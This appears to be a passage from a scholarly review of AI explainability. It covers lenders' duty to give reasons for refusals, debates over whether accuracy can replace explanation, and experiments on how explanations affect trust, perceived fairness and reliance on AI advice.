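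The lender must give the principal reasons, so it can't substitute a minor one that the applicant will find easier to accept. In this sense the duty requires faithfulness. But the lender has to give reasons only for the one refusal, and doesn't have to describe its model or say what would lead to approval. The hypothetical applicant would learn that his income and missed payment counted against him, but not that a higher income alone would get him the loan.

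In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, took the position that the duty also applies to lenders that use complex algorithms. It withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025) shows that the CFPB withdrew a later circular, on the proper use of the sample forms in Regulation B, at the same time. Those forms matter for faithfulness because a lender with a list of standard reasons may be tempted to tick the nearest one.

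The duty still applies after the withdrawal because it comes from the statute and the regulation. The withdrawal covered 67 documents on all kinds of consumer finance, so it did not single out AI. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the agency reasoned that even lawful guidance should return only if it is needed to reduce the burden of compliance. Lenders have lost an official statement of how the duty applies to complex models, and applicants have lost a convenient document to cite. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), which represents consumers' interests, argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, but judges may give them less weight.

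### Whether accuracy can replace explanation

All three laws assume that people should get reasons even from a system that is usually right. The philosopher Alex John London questioned this assumption for medicine in 2019. *Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) quotes his main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. At other times they trusted a persuasive theory about why a treatment should work, and the treatment harmed patients. Evidence from trials that a treatment helped was what justified using it.

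London thinks doctors should judge AI systems in the same way. If a hospital chooses a less accurate system because it is easier to explain, some patients' diseases will go undiagnosed and others will have unnecessary tests, and explaining the errors to these patients would do little to comfort them.

Maya Krishnan points out that statistics on a system's outcomes can reveal discrimination without any explanation of individual decisions. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma object that users who rely on an explanation tool also need a reason to believe the tool. Buijsman replies that a counterfactual explanation can correctly describe part of a system's behaviour even if it leaves most of the system opaque.

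Scott Robbins argues that explanations of AI are useful only to people who already know what a good reason looks like, and that such people could write the rules into an ordinary program instead of using machine learning. This seems too quick because, as Buijsman observes, people can recognise a cat, or good driving, without being able to write down the rules. A loan officer may similarly know that the colour of an applicant's car is a bad reason to refuse a loan without being able to write a good scoring formula.

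Buijsman replies to London that aspirin doesn't make decisions. A doctor who can't explain how a drug works can still explain why she prescribed it, for instance because it helped similar patients in trials. AI systems that help with diagnosis take part in the decision itself, and other doctors expect reasons for that decision that they can assess. This weakens the analogy between drugs and AI systems but doesn't defeat London's argument. A doctor could give the same kind of reason for following an AI system, namely that it did well in trials. Buijsman concedes that the question of reliability remains open.

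*Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) argues that even if only results matter, a system's accuracy isn't the same as the accuracy of the final decisions. People may reject good advice or accept bad advice, and institutions improve by finding and correcting their mistakes.

Some mistakes are hard to contest without an explanation. An applicant may agree with every fact on his form and still think the bank reasoned badly, for example by treating one month's income as typical of a seasonal worker's year. He can't make that argument unless he knows how the bank used the figure, and he can't learn that from the data or the system's overall accuracy.

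Explanations may also help developers prevent repeated mistakes, but the case for this is weaker. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the cause was easy to guess from the error. Subtler errors might require an explanation, but Buijsman admits that the hope of targeted repairs may be partly "wishful thinking", since developers have few ways to change a neural network apart from retraining it. If the bank compared its error rates for different kinds of applicant, it would find that the model misjudged the seasonal workers, even if it didn't yet know why.

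Accuracy figures are less useful when someone has to answer for a particular decision. Doshi-Velez and Kortz accept that overall results can be better evidence than explanations for some purposes, and are sometimes the only way to detect discrimination. But such results can't establish who was at fault in a single case. For example, a bank's 95% accuracy across its applicants doesn't show whether it treated a particular applicant properly.

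Other arguments for explanations don't depend on results. Kate Vredenburgh holds that people need explanations to look after their own interests, both in planning how to deal with an institution and in getting it to remedy its mistakes. Seth Lazar argues that those who exercise power over others through AI owe them explanations if that power is to be legitimate. On these views, even a perfectly accurate system should be explained, though this may not persuade someone who cares only about results. Buijsman accepts that if an opaque system leads to better results despite all the difficulties with reliance and correction, his argument from results gives no reason to reject it.

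He also accepts that current methods don't explain complex systems well enough, so strictly requiring such explanations would keep these systems out of high-stakes decisions. He proposes requiring an explanation of the final decision instead, and giving the AI a role that leaves people able to provide one. One health insurer, for example, used a system to approve claims that scored above a threshold. An employee examined the rest without the system's help and could therefore give a reason for every rejection.

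A bank could handle loans in the same way, so that an officer would answer for each refusal and the applicant could question her. The officer would still know that the model had not approved any of the applications she was reviewing, which might incline her to look for reasons to refuse. Her explanation also might not match her actual reasoning, because people are unreliable at describing how they reached a decision.

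## Experiments on trust, perceived fairness and blame

Besides complying with the law, a bank that explains its refusals may want applicants to trust it, consider it fair and stop blaming it. Researchers can test for these effects by giving explanations to only some people and then asking everyone the same questions.

### The average link between explainability and trust

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined the results of 90 studies and found a correlation of 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218) between the explainability of AI systems and users' trust in them. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship. The square of 0.196 is 0.038, so explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust.

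An effect of this size can still matter. If the figure came from comparing two equally large groups, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with the explanation would be more trusting in about 61 cases out of 100, compared with 50 if explanations made no difference. That might matter to a bank with thousands of customers, although the bank would learn little about any one of them.

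Results also differed widely between studies. Atf and Lewis used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true correlation varies between settings and estimates its mean. They attribute about 78% of the variation in results to real differences between studies and the rest to chance. The spread they report implies a standard deviation of about 0.095 between settings, so if the true correlations follow a bell curve, most lie between zero and nearly 0.4. The narrow interval from 0.174 to 0.218 describes the uncertainty about the average, so a bank can't use it to predict what explanations will do for its own system.

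The paper reports its main result inconsistently. Another passage gives the correlation as 0.194, with an interval from 0.174 to 0.210. The test statistic there is much smaller and would imply a wider interval, roughly 0.15 to 0.24. Atf and Lewis also call the correlation "moderate" in some places and "weak" in others, though it is weak by the scale they cite.

The choice of studies raises more serious doubts. Atf and Lewis searched three databases for papers from 2017 to 2024 that mention both "explainability" and "trust", so they may have missed papers that used "transparency" or "reliance" instead. They kept 90 of 1,305 records and excluded studies that did not report the main statistics. That exclusion could favour positive results, because researchers who find no effect sometimes write only that the difference was not significant. Atf and Lewis checked for missing studies with a funnel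 plot, which shows each result against its precision, and considered it symmetrical, but they report no statistical test of the symmetry.

Atf and Lewis also don't explain how they put the 90 studies on one scale, when 60 measured trust with questionnaires and 30 with methods such as interviews and observation. Their definition of trust covers both "trust empowerment", where people get all the relevant information and decide for themselves, and "trust enforcement", where someone presents selected data to gain their trust. Their average could therefore include both honest accounts of a model's weaknesses and sales material.

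Atf and Lewis also don't say how many of the studies were experiments. People who like a system may rate it as both explainable and trustworthy, which would produce a correlation even if explanations had no effect on trust. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) gave 286 people reading questions to answer with the help of a virtual agent, and assigned them to one of seven kinds of explanation or to none. People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it considerably more, but Silva and colleagues stress that they did not investigate whether explainability caused the trust. The explanations made no difference to how often people followed the agent's advice.

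Some of the remaining variation in trust depends on who made the system. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped to design a tool that calculated their carbon footprints. The residents trusted the tool largely because researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking to profit from it, and the detailed account of the calculations had little effect on them.

### Whether the content of an explanation matters

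The studies in Mueller and colleagues' 2019 review had no control group that received deficient explanations, so they could not show whether an explanation's content matters. One remedy is to give some people an empty explanation, an idea that comes from a field experiment with a copying machine in *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978).

An experimenter approached 120 people who were about to use a university library's copier and asked to go first. Some heard only the request, some also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush"), and others heard what the psychologists called a placebic reason ("because I have to make copies"), which added no information because anyone using a copier has to make copies. The favour was small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

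| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% of 15 | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large favour | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

When the favour was small, people agreed as often after the empty reason as after the real one. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz concluded that people often follow a familiar script, in which they agree to a request because it comes with a reason, without considering what the reason is. The empty reason had no effect when the favour was large.

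The evidence is weak. In the blog post *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the famous result depends on two groups of 15 people. When the small and large favours are combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The 12.5-point difference between no reason and the empty reason has a standard error of about 11 points, so chance could easily have produced it. One of the two experimenters also knew the hypotheses.

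Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness*, repeated the procedure with different reasons. People agreed less often when the reason was within the speaker's control ("because I don't want to wait") than when it wasn't ("because I feel really sick"), so they were evidently listening. Two further studies, with 42 and 96 people, did not reproduce the original result. The replication was only partial, because the conditions and wording differed. Langer's group replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. Gelman observes that this is a much weaker claim than the popular one that almost any "because" gets people to agree.

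Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to AI. They asked 30 people with a background in IT to plan a diet for their mother with a mock-up of a phone app that had no working algorithm. Ten people received no explanations, and ten received empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten read that the algorithm would use the details to calculate their mother's calorie and nutrient needs, and also saw how certain the system was.

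Two of the ten people given no explanation agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine of those given empty explanations and all ten of those given real ones. Eight people with empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with real explanations, though four of those six agreed strongly.

The app also recommended salad for lunch, which the mother disliked. Nobody without an explanation chose it, while four people in each of the other groups did. The placebic explanation told people that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. That reason is worthless, but the promise is information, and the four people in this group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother. Some of the effect may therefore come from the promise.

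Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests because the groups were so small, and they warn that the results may not apply to other systems. Their task, planning a diet for an imaginary mother, is also much like the small favour at the copier. A refused loan is more like the large favour, for which the empty reason had no effect.

Later results are mixed. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several studies of empty explanations. In one, by Bingjie Liu, such explanations raised trust when people thought they came from a human but not when they thought they came from a machine. In another, by Pias and colleagues, empty explanations made people agree more with an AI classifier.

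In Shymanski and colleagues' own experiment, 189 people had to choose the best age for fictional Americans to claim their Social Security pensions. In a practice round, everyone saw the correct answer after each case. A third also got useful explanations from an AI agent, a third got empty ones, and a third got none. Everyone then took a test without help. Those who had received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who had received empty ones, and earned more bonus money than either of the other groups. The empty explanations were no better than none. Yet people rated the useful and empty explanations as equally satisfying.

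Satisfaction is different from trust, and researchers wrote the explanations by hand. Still, the experiment shows that people can fail to notice whether an explanation has taught them anything.

Explanations with poor content can also lower people's trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed people an image classifier with either explanations that made sense to humans or weaker ones that made less sense. Those who saw the weaker explanations significantly underestimated the classifier's accuracy. This result probably differs from the diet app's because a vague sentence contains nothing to object to, while people can see that a highlighted patch of sky has little to do with recognising a dog.

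### Explanations written by a language model

A language model can turn a technical chart into fluent prose. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, tested how people respond to this. They showed 128 people, recruited online, charts that explained a model's output in seven situations, including credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once alone and once with a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI. The order was reversed for half of the experiment.

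After each chart, participants rated their understanding of how the model worked and their trust in its prediction on a five-point scale. With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and average trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People who rarely used explanation tools gained the most.

Truss and colleagues then asked whether the gain in trust came about through the gain in understanding. They used a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that runs through an intermediate variable and the part that doesn't:

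1. The texts raised rated understanding by 0.351 points.
2. For each extra point by which a person's understanding rose, their trust rose by a further 0.682 points.
3. Multiplying the two gives 0.239, the part of the gain in trust that runs through understanding.
4. The whole gain was 0.255 points, which leaves only 0.016 for everything else, an amount that the analysis could not distinguish from zero.

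This seems to support the first steps of the path that Mueller and colleagues assumed, from explanation to understanding to trust. But the researchers varied only the texts, not people's understanding, so the analysis can't establish whether understanding or trust came first. People may have felt they understood the model because they had come to trust it. A pleasant, confident text may also have raised both ratings, especially since each came from a single question and both questions were on the same page.

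More importantly, participants said that they understood, but nobody tested whether they did. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that a logical-sounding text may create an illusion of understanding, and recommend comprehension checks for future work. There is some evidence for this illusion. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Michael Chromik and others found that people given inadequate explanations rated their own understanding lower after a test.

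The texts also contained more than explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol had instructions to mention any relevant improvements in accuracy and to end with how the chart helps real users. Participants read in one text that such images had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This is a good reason to trust the system, but it doesn't explain how the model works. A control group that read equally fluent but empty texts would have shown how much the explanations themselves contributed.

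The result is fairly stable within these limits. Only 75 of the 128 participants passed all the attention checks, but their gains were about the same as those of the full group. An earlier sample of 63 people, who read texts by an older model, showed similar gains. The experiment gives good evidence that such texts make people feel better informed and more trusting. Truss and colleagues did not compare reliable models with unreliable ones, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether those feelings are justified.

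### Perceived fairness

An explanation can affect how fair a decision seems without changing the decision. Shymanski and colleagues mention a study by Lee and others about moderators who removed online posts. Empty explanations made people think human moderators were less biased, but had no such effect for AI moderators. This resembles Liu's finding about trust. Perhaps people take an empty explanation as a sign of good will when it comes from a person but not when it comes from a machine.

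A person who suspects discrimination will look for mentions of race and gender in an explanation. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes an experiment in which some of 41 domain experts saw a model's inner workings, while others saw only one of three explanations of it. Those who saw the inner workings found the model untrustworthy, but two of the explanations misled people into trusting it. Trust appeared to depend mainly on whether the explanation mentioned race and gender.

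Unlike the people in the popular version of the copier story, the experts paid attention to content. Their criterion was sensible, since a model that uses race to judge people deserves suspicion. But they could apply it only to what they were shown, so an explanation that left out a stand-in for race, such as a postcode, might reassure them too. People in workshops held by Woodruff and colleagues hoped that explanations would expose discrimination. The experiment with the experts suggests that explanations can also hide it, at least when someone designs them to mislead.

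The experts said whether they trusted the model, which is not quite the same as judging it fair. An applicant might consider a model fair but bad at predicting who repays. To learn whether explanations help people recognise unfairness, researchers would have to show people both fair and unfair decisions. A good explanation should make the unfair ones seem less fair. If it raised the ratings of both, it would have made people more content without helping them recognise unfairness, and the bank would receive fewer complaints about unfair decisions.

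### Blame

Someone who considers a refusal unfair may still not know whom to blame for it. Eiband, Truss, Shymanski and their colleagues did not ask participants who was responsible for a bad decision, so the experiments on trust and satisfaction do not address blame. Research on how people judge each other suggests that explanations could affect blame, but does not settle whether they would increase or reduce it.

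Suppose the lender's model rejects a seasonal worker who would have repaid, because he applied in a poor month. If the letter mentions only his low income, readers may blame him. If it says that the model used only one month's income, they may blame its designers. If they learn that the loan officer saw this explanation before she signed, they may blame her more than if she had seen none, because she had a chance to notice the mistake.

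All three predictions are plausible and could be tested together. Participants would all read about the same mistaken refusal, but with different explanations, and would divide the blame among the applicant, the officer, the managers and the developers. The experiment would need to vary what the officer knew separately from what the participant knows, because an explanation given to the officer changes what people could expect of her, while one given to the participant changes only how the participant sees the case.

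Even a clear result would not change who is accountable, since the bank has to answer to the regulator no matter who is blamed. But a bank might like an explanation because it moves blame onto the officer or the applicant.

### Trust ratings and justified trust

Trust ratings are useful to a manager who wants staff to accept a new tool. They measure how staff feel about it, and low ratings may predict that staff will avoid it. But ratings can't show whether trust is justified unless the study includes systems or answers of different quality, which the MediBot experiments did not.

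*How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers that were right 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. Explanations did not raise people's reported trust in any of them. They lowered trust in the best classifier, where trust was justified, possibly because its reasons looked odd even though its answers were right. They made no difference to trust in the worst, which people distrusted anyway. Lower trust would have been welcome if the best classifier had been bad, so measuring only whether explanations raise trust is not enough to judge whether they help.

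People can also miss less extreme differences in quality. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), an experiment with AI systems that retrieve documents to answer questions, users' trust did not always match the objective quality of the answers. Some participants ignored the explanations when they felt they already knew the topic.

Some researchers have therefore stopped using questionnaires to measure trust. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) cites complaints that such scales are unreliable and that people misread the items, and instead measures how much participants rely on the system. This avoids the problems of self-report, but greater reliance, like a higher rating, doesn't prove that trust is justified.

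Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used a design that comes closer. They gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems together with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem, and they earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged to be right or wrong. They were divided into five groups of 25. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments both for and against it.

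The last two columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy figures that Palod and colleagues report.

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 8 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 13 |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 75% | 58% | 17 |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 21 |
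| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 21 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their numbers don't fully support this. They define false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, and it was highest, at 47%, in the group that saw no explanations. The full reasoning trace made people accept slightly more wrong answers but many more right ones. Overall, this group judged as many answers correctly as the group that saw arguments for and against.

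However, people with the full trace were more likely to accept a wrong answer, while those who saw both sides were more likely to reject a right one. Which error is worse depends on the stakes, and a bank that fears bad loans would tolerate different errors from a doctor who fears missing a disease. The differences are also uncertain, because each group judged only about 95 wrong answers. For instance, people who saw the explanation arguing for the answer accepted about five more wrong answers than people who saw no explanation.

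The overall acceptance rate, like an average trust rating, can hide such differences. People who saw only the answer and people who saw arguments for and against it accepted the same share of answers, 57%, but those who saw the arguments accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

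## Experiments on reliance and decision accuracy

Trust ratings can't show whether explanations improve loan officers' decisions, so other experiments record which recommendations people follow and how many of those are right.

Suppose an officer approves or rejects 100 applications, and the model's recommendation is right for 80 of them. The table compares her decisions before and after the bank adds explanations.

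| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 56 of 80 (70%) | 60 of 80 (75%) |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Reliance (all recommendations followed) | 64 | 72 |
| Correct decisions | 56 + 12 = 68 | 60 + 8 = 68 |

With explanations, she follows the model in 72 cases instead of 64, but she is still right in 68 because she accepts four more right recommendations and four more wrong ones. She is also less discerning, following right advice only 15 percentage points more often than wrong advice, down from 30. If she had accepted every recommendation without reading the applications, she would have made 80 correct decisions.

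If p is the share of recommendations that are right, accuracy changes as follows:

change in accuracy = p × (change in right advice followed) − (1 − p) × (change in wrong advice followed)

For the officer, this is 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0. If both rates had risen by 10 points, she would have made 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 more correct decisions without getting any better at telling good advice from bad. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't prove that an explanation helped her judge the advice.

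### What the officer would have decided alone

Some apparent reliance is coincidence, because the officer may have reached the same answer as the model on her own. Researchers can check for this by asking for her decision before showing her the model's recommendation, then letting her change her mind. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure, and about half reported two measures that depend on it. Relative AI reliance is how often she switches when her first answer is wrong and the model is right. Relative self-reliance is how often she keeps her first answer when it is right and the model is wrong.

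Suppose that in her 100 decisions with explanations, the officer never changes an answer that matches the model's advice. In the 80 cases with right advice, she first gets 50 right and 30 wrong, then corrects 10 of the wrong answers. Her relative AI reliance is 10/30, or 33%. In the 20 cases with wrong advice, she first gets 12 right and 8 wrong, then switches 4 of her right answers to wrong ones and keeps 8. Her relative self-reliance is 8/12, or 67%. The ordinary count gives 12 cases of overreliance, but in 8 of them she would have made the same mistake without the model.

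Studies that make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's may find more careful behaviour than a bank would get from a screen that shows the recommendation from the start, because committing first is known to reduce overreliance.

Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. Sixteen of the 22 studies reported accuracy, 13 overreliance and only 8 under-reliance. Measuring overreliance without under-reliance can mislead, because an intervention that made officers reject every recommendation would remove all overreliance and look like a complete success.

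### Explanations compared with a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) examined early experiments that seemed to show that explanations improve decisions, and found that in almost all of them the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI that explained itself, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. People could have improved just by agreeing with the AI more often, so the gain didn't show that the explanations had informed them.

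Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people online, who either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The researchers made the AI about as accurate as the participants. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI's answer.

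On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%, better than either alone. Accuracy was 88% when the influential words were also highlighted, which is not significantly different. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, much as in the officer's case.

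Book reviews were an exception, as explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, and Bansal and colleagues suspect that participants noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and became warier.

The comparison group saw a confidence score, as did everyone who saw an explanation, and a low score already warns people of a possible error. The results therefore don't rule out that explanations are more useful than a bare recommendation. The LSAT explanations also gave people little chance to catch errors, because a researcher adapted them from a preparation book and, where the book offered nothing, wrote a logical-sounding argument for the wrong answer in the same style.

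Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second-choice answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Doubting the AI may not be enough to improve accuracy, since an LSAT participant who rejected its answer still had to choose among three others.

Meta-analyses are no more encouraging. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, cite Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. That analysis covered AI assistance in general. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues looked specifically at explanations and found that those based on features or rules often add nothing to what people achieve with the AI's prediction alone.

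The review by Raees and Papangelis found similarly mixed results for appropriate reliance. Its tally covers other interventions as well as explanations, and includes seven studies with positive effects, five with negative effects and six with no clear effect. It lists explanations based on examples or on important features as having no effect, while second opinions and designs that make people think harder did better. The tally counts large and tiny effects equally, and the studies used different tasks and measures, so it can't show how much any intervention would help a bank.

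### Explanations written to persuade

Language models can write explanations meant to persuade, so researchers can use them to test Miller's suggestion that a convincing explanation may win people over. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how forceful the model's arguments were and measured what people decided.

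The researchers recruited 320 people online and divided them into eight groups of 40. Four groups judged whether a person's income was above a threshold, from facts such as age, education and marital status. The other four judged whether a student had passed a course. In each set, one group saw only a prediction by GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. The other three also saw the model's explanation, written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The text appeared word by word, and people could answer only when it was complete. Each participant judged 20 cases, rated their confidence in each answer and then learned whether it was right. The model was right in roughly 72% to 76% of the income cases and 67% to 69% of the student cases.

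Marusich and colleagues predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the model more and decide less accurately, but neither prediction held. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions (p = 0.44). Reliance differed significantly (p = 0.03), but only the neutral explanations raised it significantly above its level with the prediction alone. The increase with the persuasive explanations was close to significant, and reliance was lower with the extremely persuasive ones.

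The extreme explanations used exaggerated and manipulative language, and people may not have believed them. The experiment is stronger evidence against heavy-handed persuasion than against Miller's suggestion, since a neutral tone may be more convincing. Every explanation supported the prediction the model had made, so the results don't apply to explanations designed to deceive.

Marusich and colleagues examined why people who followed a fairly accurate model more often did not make better decisions. People who saw only predictions followed right ones more often than wrong ones. With explanations, reliance on wrong predictions rose by as much as reliance on right ones, and in some groups by more. If a model is right 70% of the time, a rise of 5 percentage points in both should still improve accuracy by 2 points, but groups of this size could easily be too small to detect that gain. A larger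 rise for wrong predictions could eliminate it. This part of the analysis was exploratory, and the main text has no significance test for the apparent decline in people's ability to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

Two other exploratory results count against persuasive explanations. People took longer to answer after the extremely persuasive explanations, even though timing started only once the full text was on the screen. About 23% of people in the two persuasive conditions were more accurate than the model, compared with about 31% of those who saw neutral explanations or none, though this difference was not significant. No style of explanation clearly changed how well people's confidence matched their accuracy.

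OpenAI had released newer models by the time data collection ended. Marusich and colleagues compared explanations from some of these models with the original explanations and expect similar results, but they have not repeated the experiment with people.

### Two assessments of the same car

Explanations slightly improved decisions in an experiment by Mishra and colleagues. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. The participants had bought or assessed used cars before, but none was a professional dealer or appraiser. Three car experts had decided the correct answers in advance. Each participant judged 16 listings with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, which was right about 12 of them.

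The model gave overall advice based on both the photographs and the specifications, such as age and mileage. Some participants also saw its output from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Half of the participants received written explanations. The two middle columns below are calculated from the outcome shares that Mishra and colleagues report.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
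|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 68% | 56% | 61.8% |
| Overall and separate advice | 72% | 64% | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 72% | 60% | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, all explained | 77% | 65% | 66.9% |

Mishra and colleagues define appropriate reliance as a correct final decision, so their measure is one of accuracy. Explanations raised it by 2.1 points among people who saw only the overall advice and by 3.8 points among those who also saw the separate advice. Only the larger gain was significant on its own. The combined effect was significant in their planned one-sided test (p = 0.025), which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, but would be borderline in a two-sided test.

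Between the first row and the last, people became about 9 points more likely to follow right advice and about 8 points more likely to follow wrong advice. Because the model was right 75% of the time, this was enough to improve their accuracy. Better judgement of the advice doesn't seem to explain the gain. Mishra and colleagues cite Schoeffer and colleagues' term for this, the "blind-adherence paradox". Even the best group was less accurate than the model.

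In the experiment by Mishra and colleagues, explanations alone significantly increased how often people followed right advice and made no significant difference to how often they followed wrong advice. But the difference between these two effects was not itself significant. Each person saw only four listings with wrong advice, so the test could have missed a modest improvement in spotting errors.

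Showing people the model's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications had a more worrying effect. When the two assessments agreed, seeing them made people follow right advice more often (80% instead of 71%) but reject wrong advice less often (25% instead of 38%). Agreement was not a sign of accuracy, because the researchers had chosen listings so that the model was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. When the assessments disagreed, showing them had almost no effect.

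People may have treated the two assessments as independent opinions, although both came from the same model and could share its errors. A bank could create the same impression by showing an officer one score based on an applicant's bank statements and another based on his application form. If the same model produces both scores, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two colleagues.

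### The cost of checking

Checking a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it, so some researchers use "cognitive forcing", a design that makes people think before they can accept advice, for instance by delaying the explanation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that such designs reduced overreliance significantly more than simple explanations did, though they mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work. Participants also performed best with the designs they trusted least, so a bank that chose its software by officers' trust ratings might choose the wrong one.

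Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, note that these designs also made people follow right advice less often. They propose instead using explanations that make checking much easier, because they think people overrely when checking seems to take more effort than it is worth.

As a rough illustration, suppose the loan officer knows that 20% of the model's recommendations are wrong, and she considers a wrong decision as bad as losing 30 minutes. If a check always reveals the error, it is worth up to 0.2 × 30 = 6 minutes of her time.

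| Minutes to check without an explanation | Minutes to check with one | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 12 | Accepts the recommendation unchecked either way |
| 15 | 4 | Starts checking when she gets explanations |
| 5 | 4 | Checks either way |

The explanation reduces overreliance only in the middle row. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments resembled the first row. For example, when someone answers a question about a passage, reading and assessing the AI's explanation may take about as much effort as working out the answer from the passage.

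They tested the idea with mazes, in five studies with 731 participants. People had to find which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI suggested an exit that was correct 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the route ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Checking the route was little help in a small maze, which people could easily solve themselves, but it saved a lot of work in a large one.

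As predicted, highlighted routes made no difference to overreliance in the small mazes and reduced it in the largest, where they also seemed to improve accuracy. Vasconcelos and colleagues also expected a reduction in the medium mazes but did not find one, so the theory doesn't yet predict how hard a task must be before explanations help. In further experiments that supported other parts of the theory, explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and people followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more money.

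In the maze task, unlike most decisions people make with AI, an explanation can prove the answer. If a highlighted route reaches an exit without crossing a wall, that exit is correct. In other decisions, an explanation can make a fact easy to check without making the decision easy to check. A loan officer can check whether an applicant missed a payment, for example, but no explanation of the model can prove that the applicant will repay the loan.

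Fact-checking lies somewhere in between, because a reader can compare an AI's verdict with the documents behind it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict and two documents they could open. One claim was that a windmill could "spin until it falls apart" without generating the energy it took to build. The model judged this false, but with only 31% certainty.

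A third of the participants saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the evidence conflicted or agreed. The rest saw only the verdict and the model's certainty. Everyone then chose either to use the verdict or to do more research. The verdicts were right for half of the claims.

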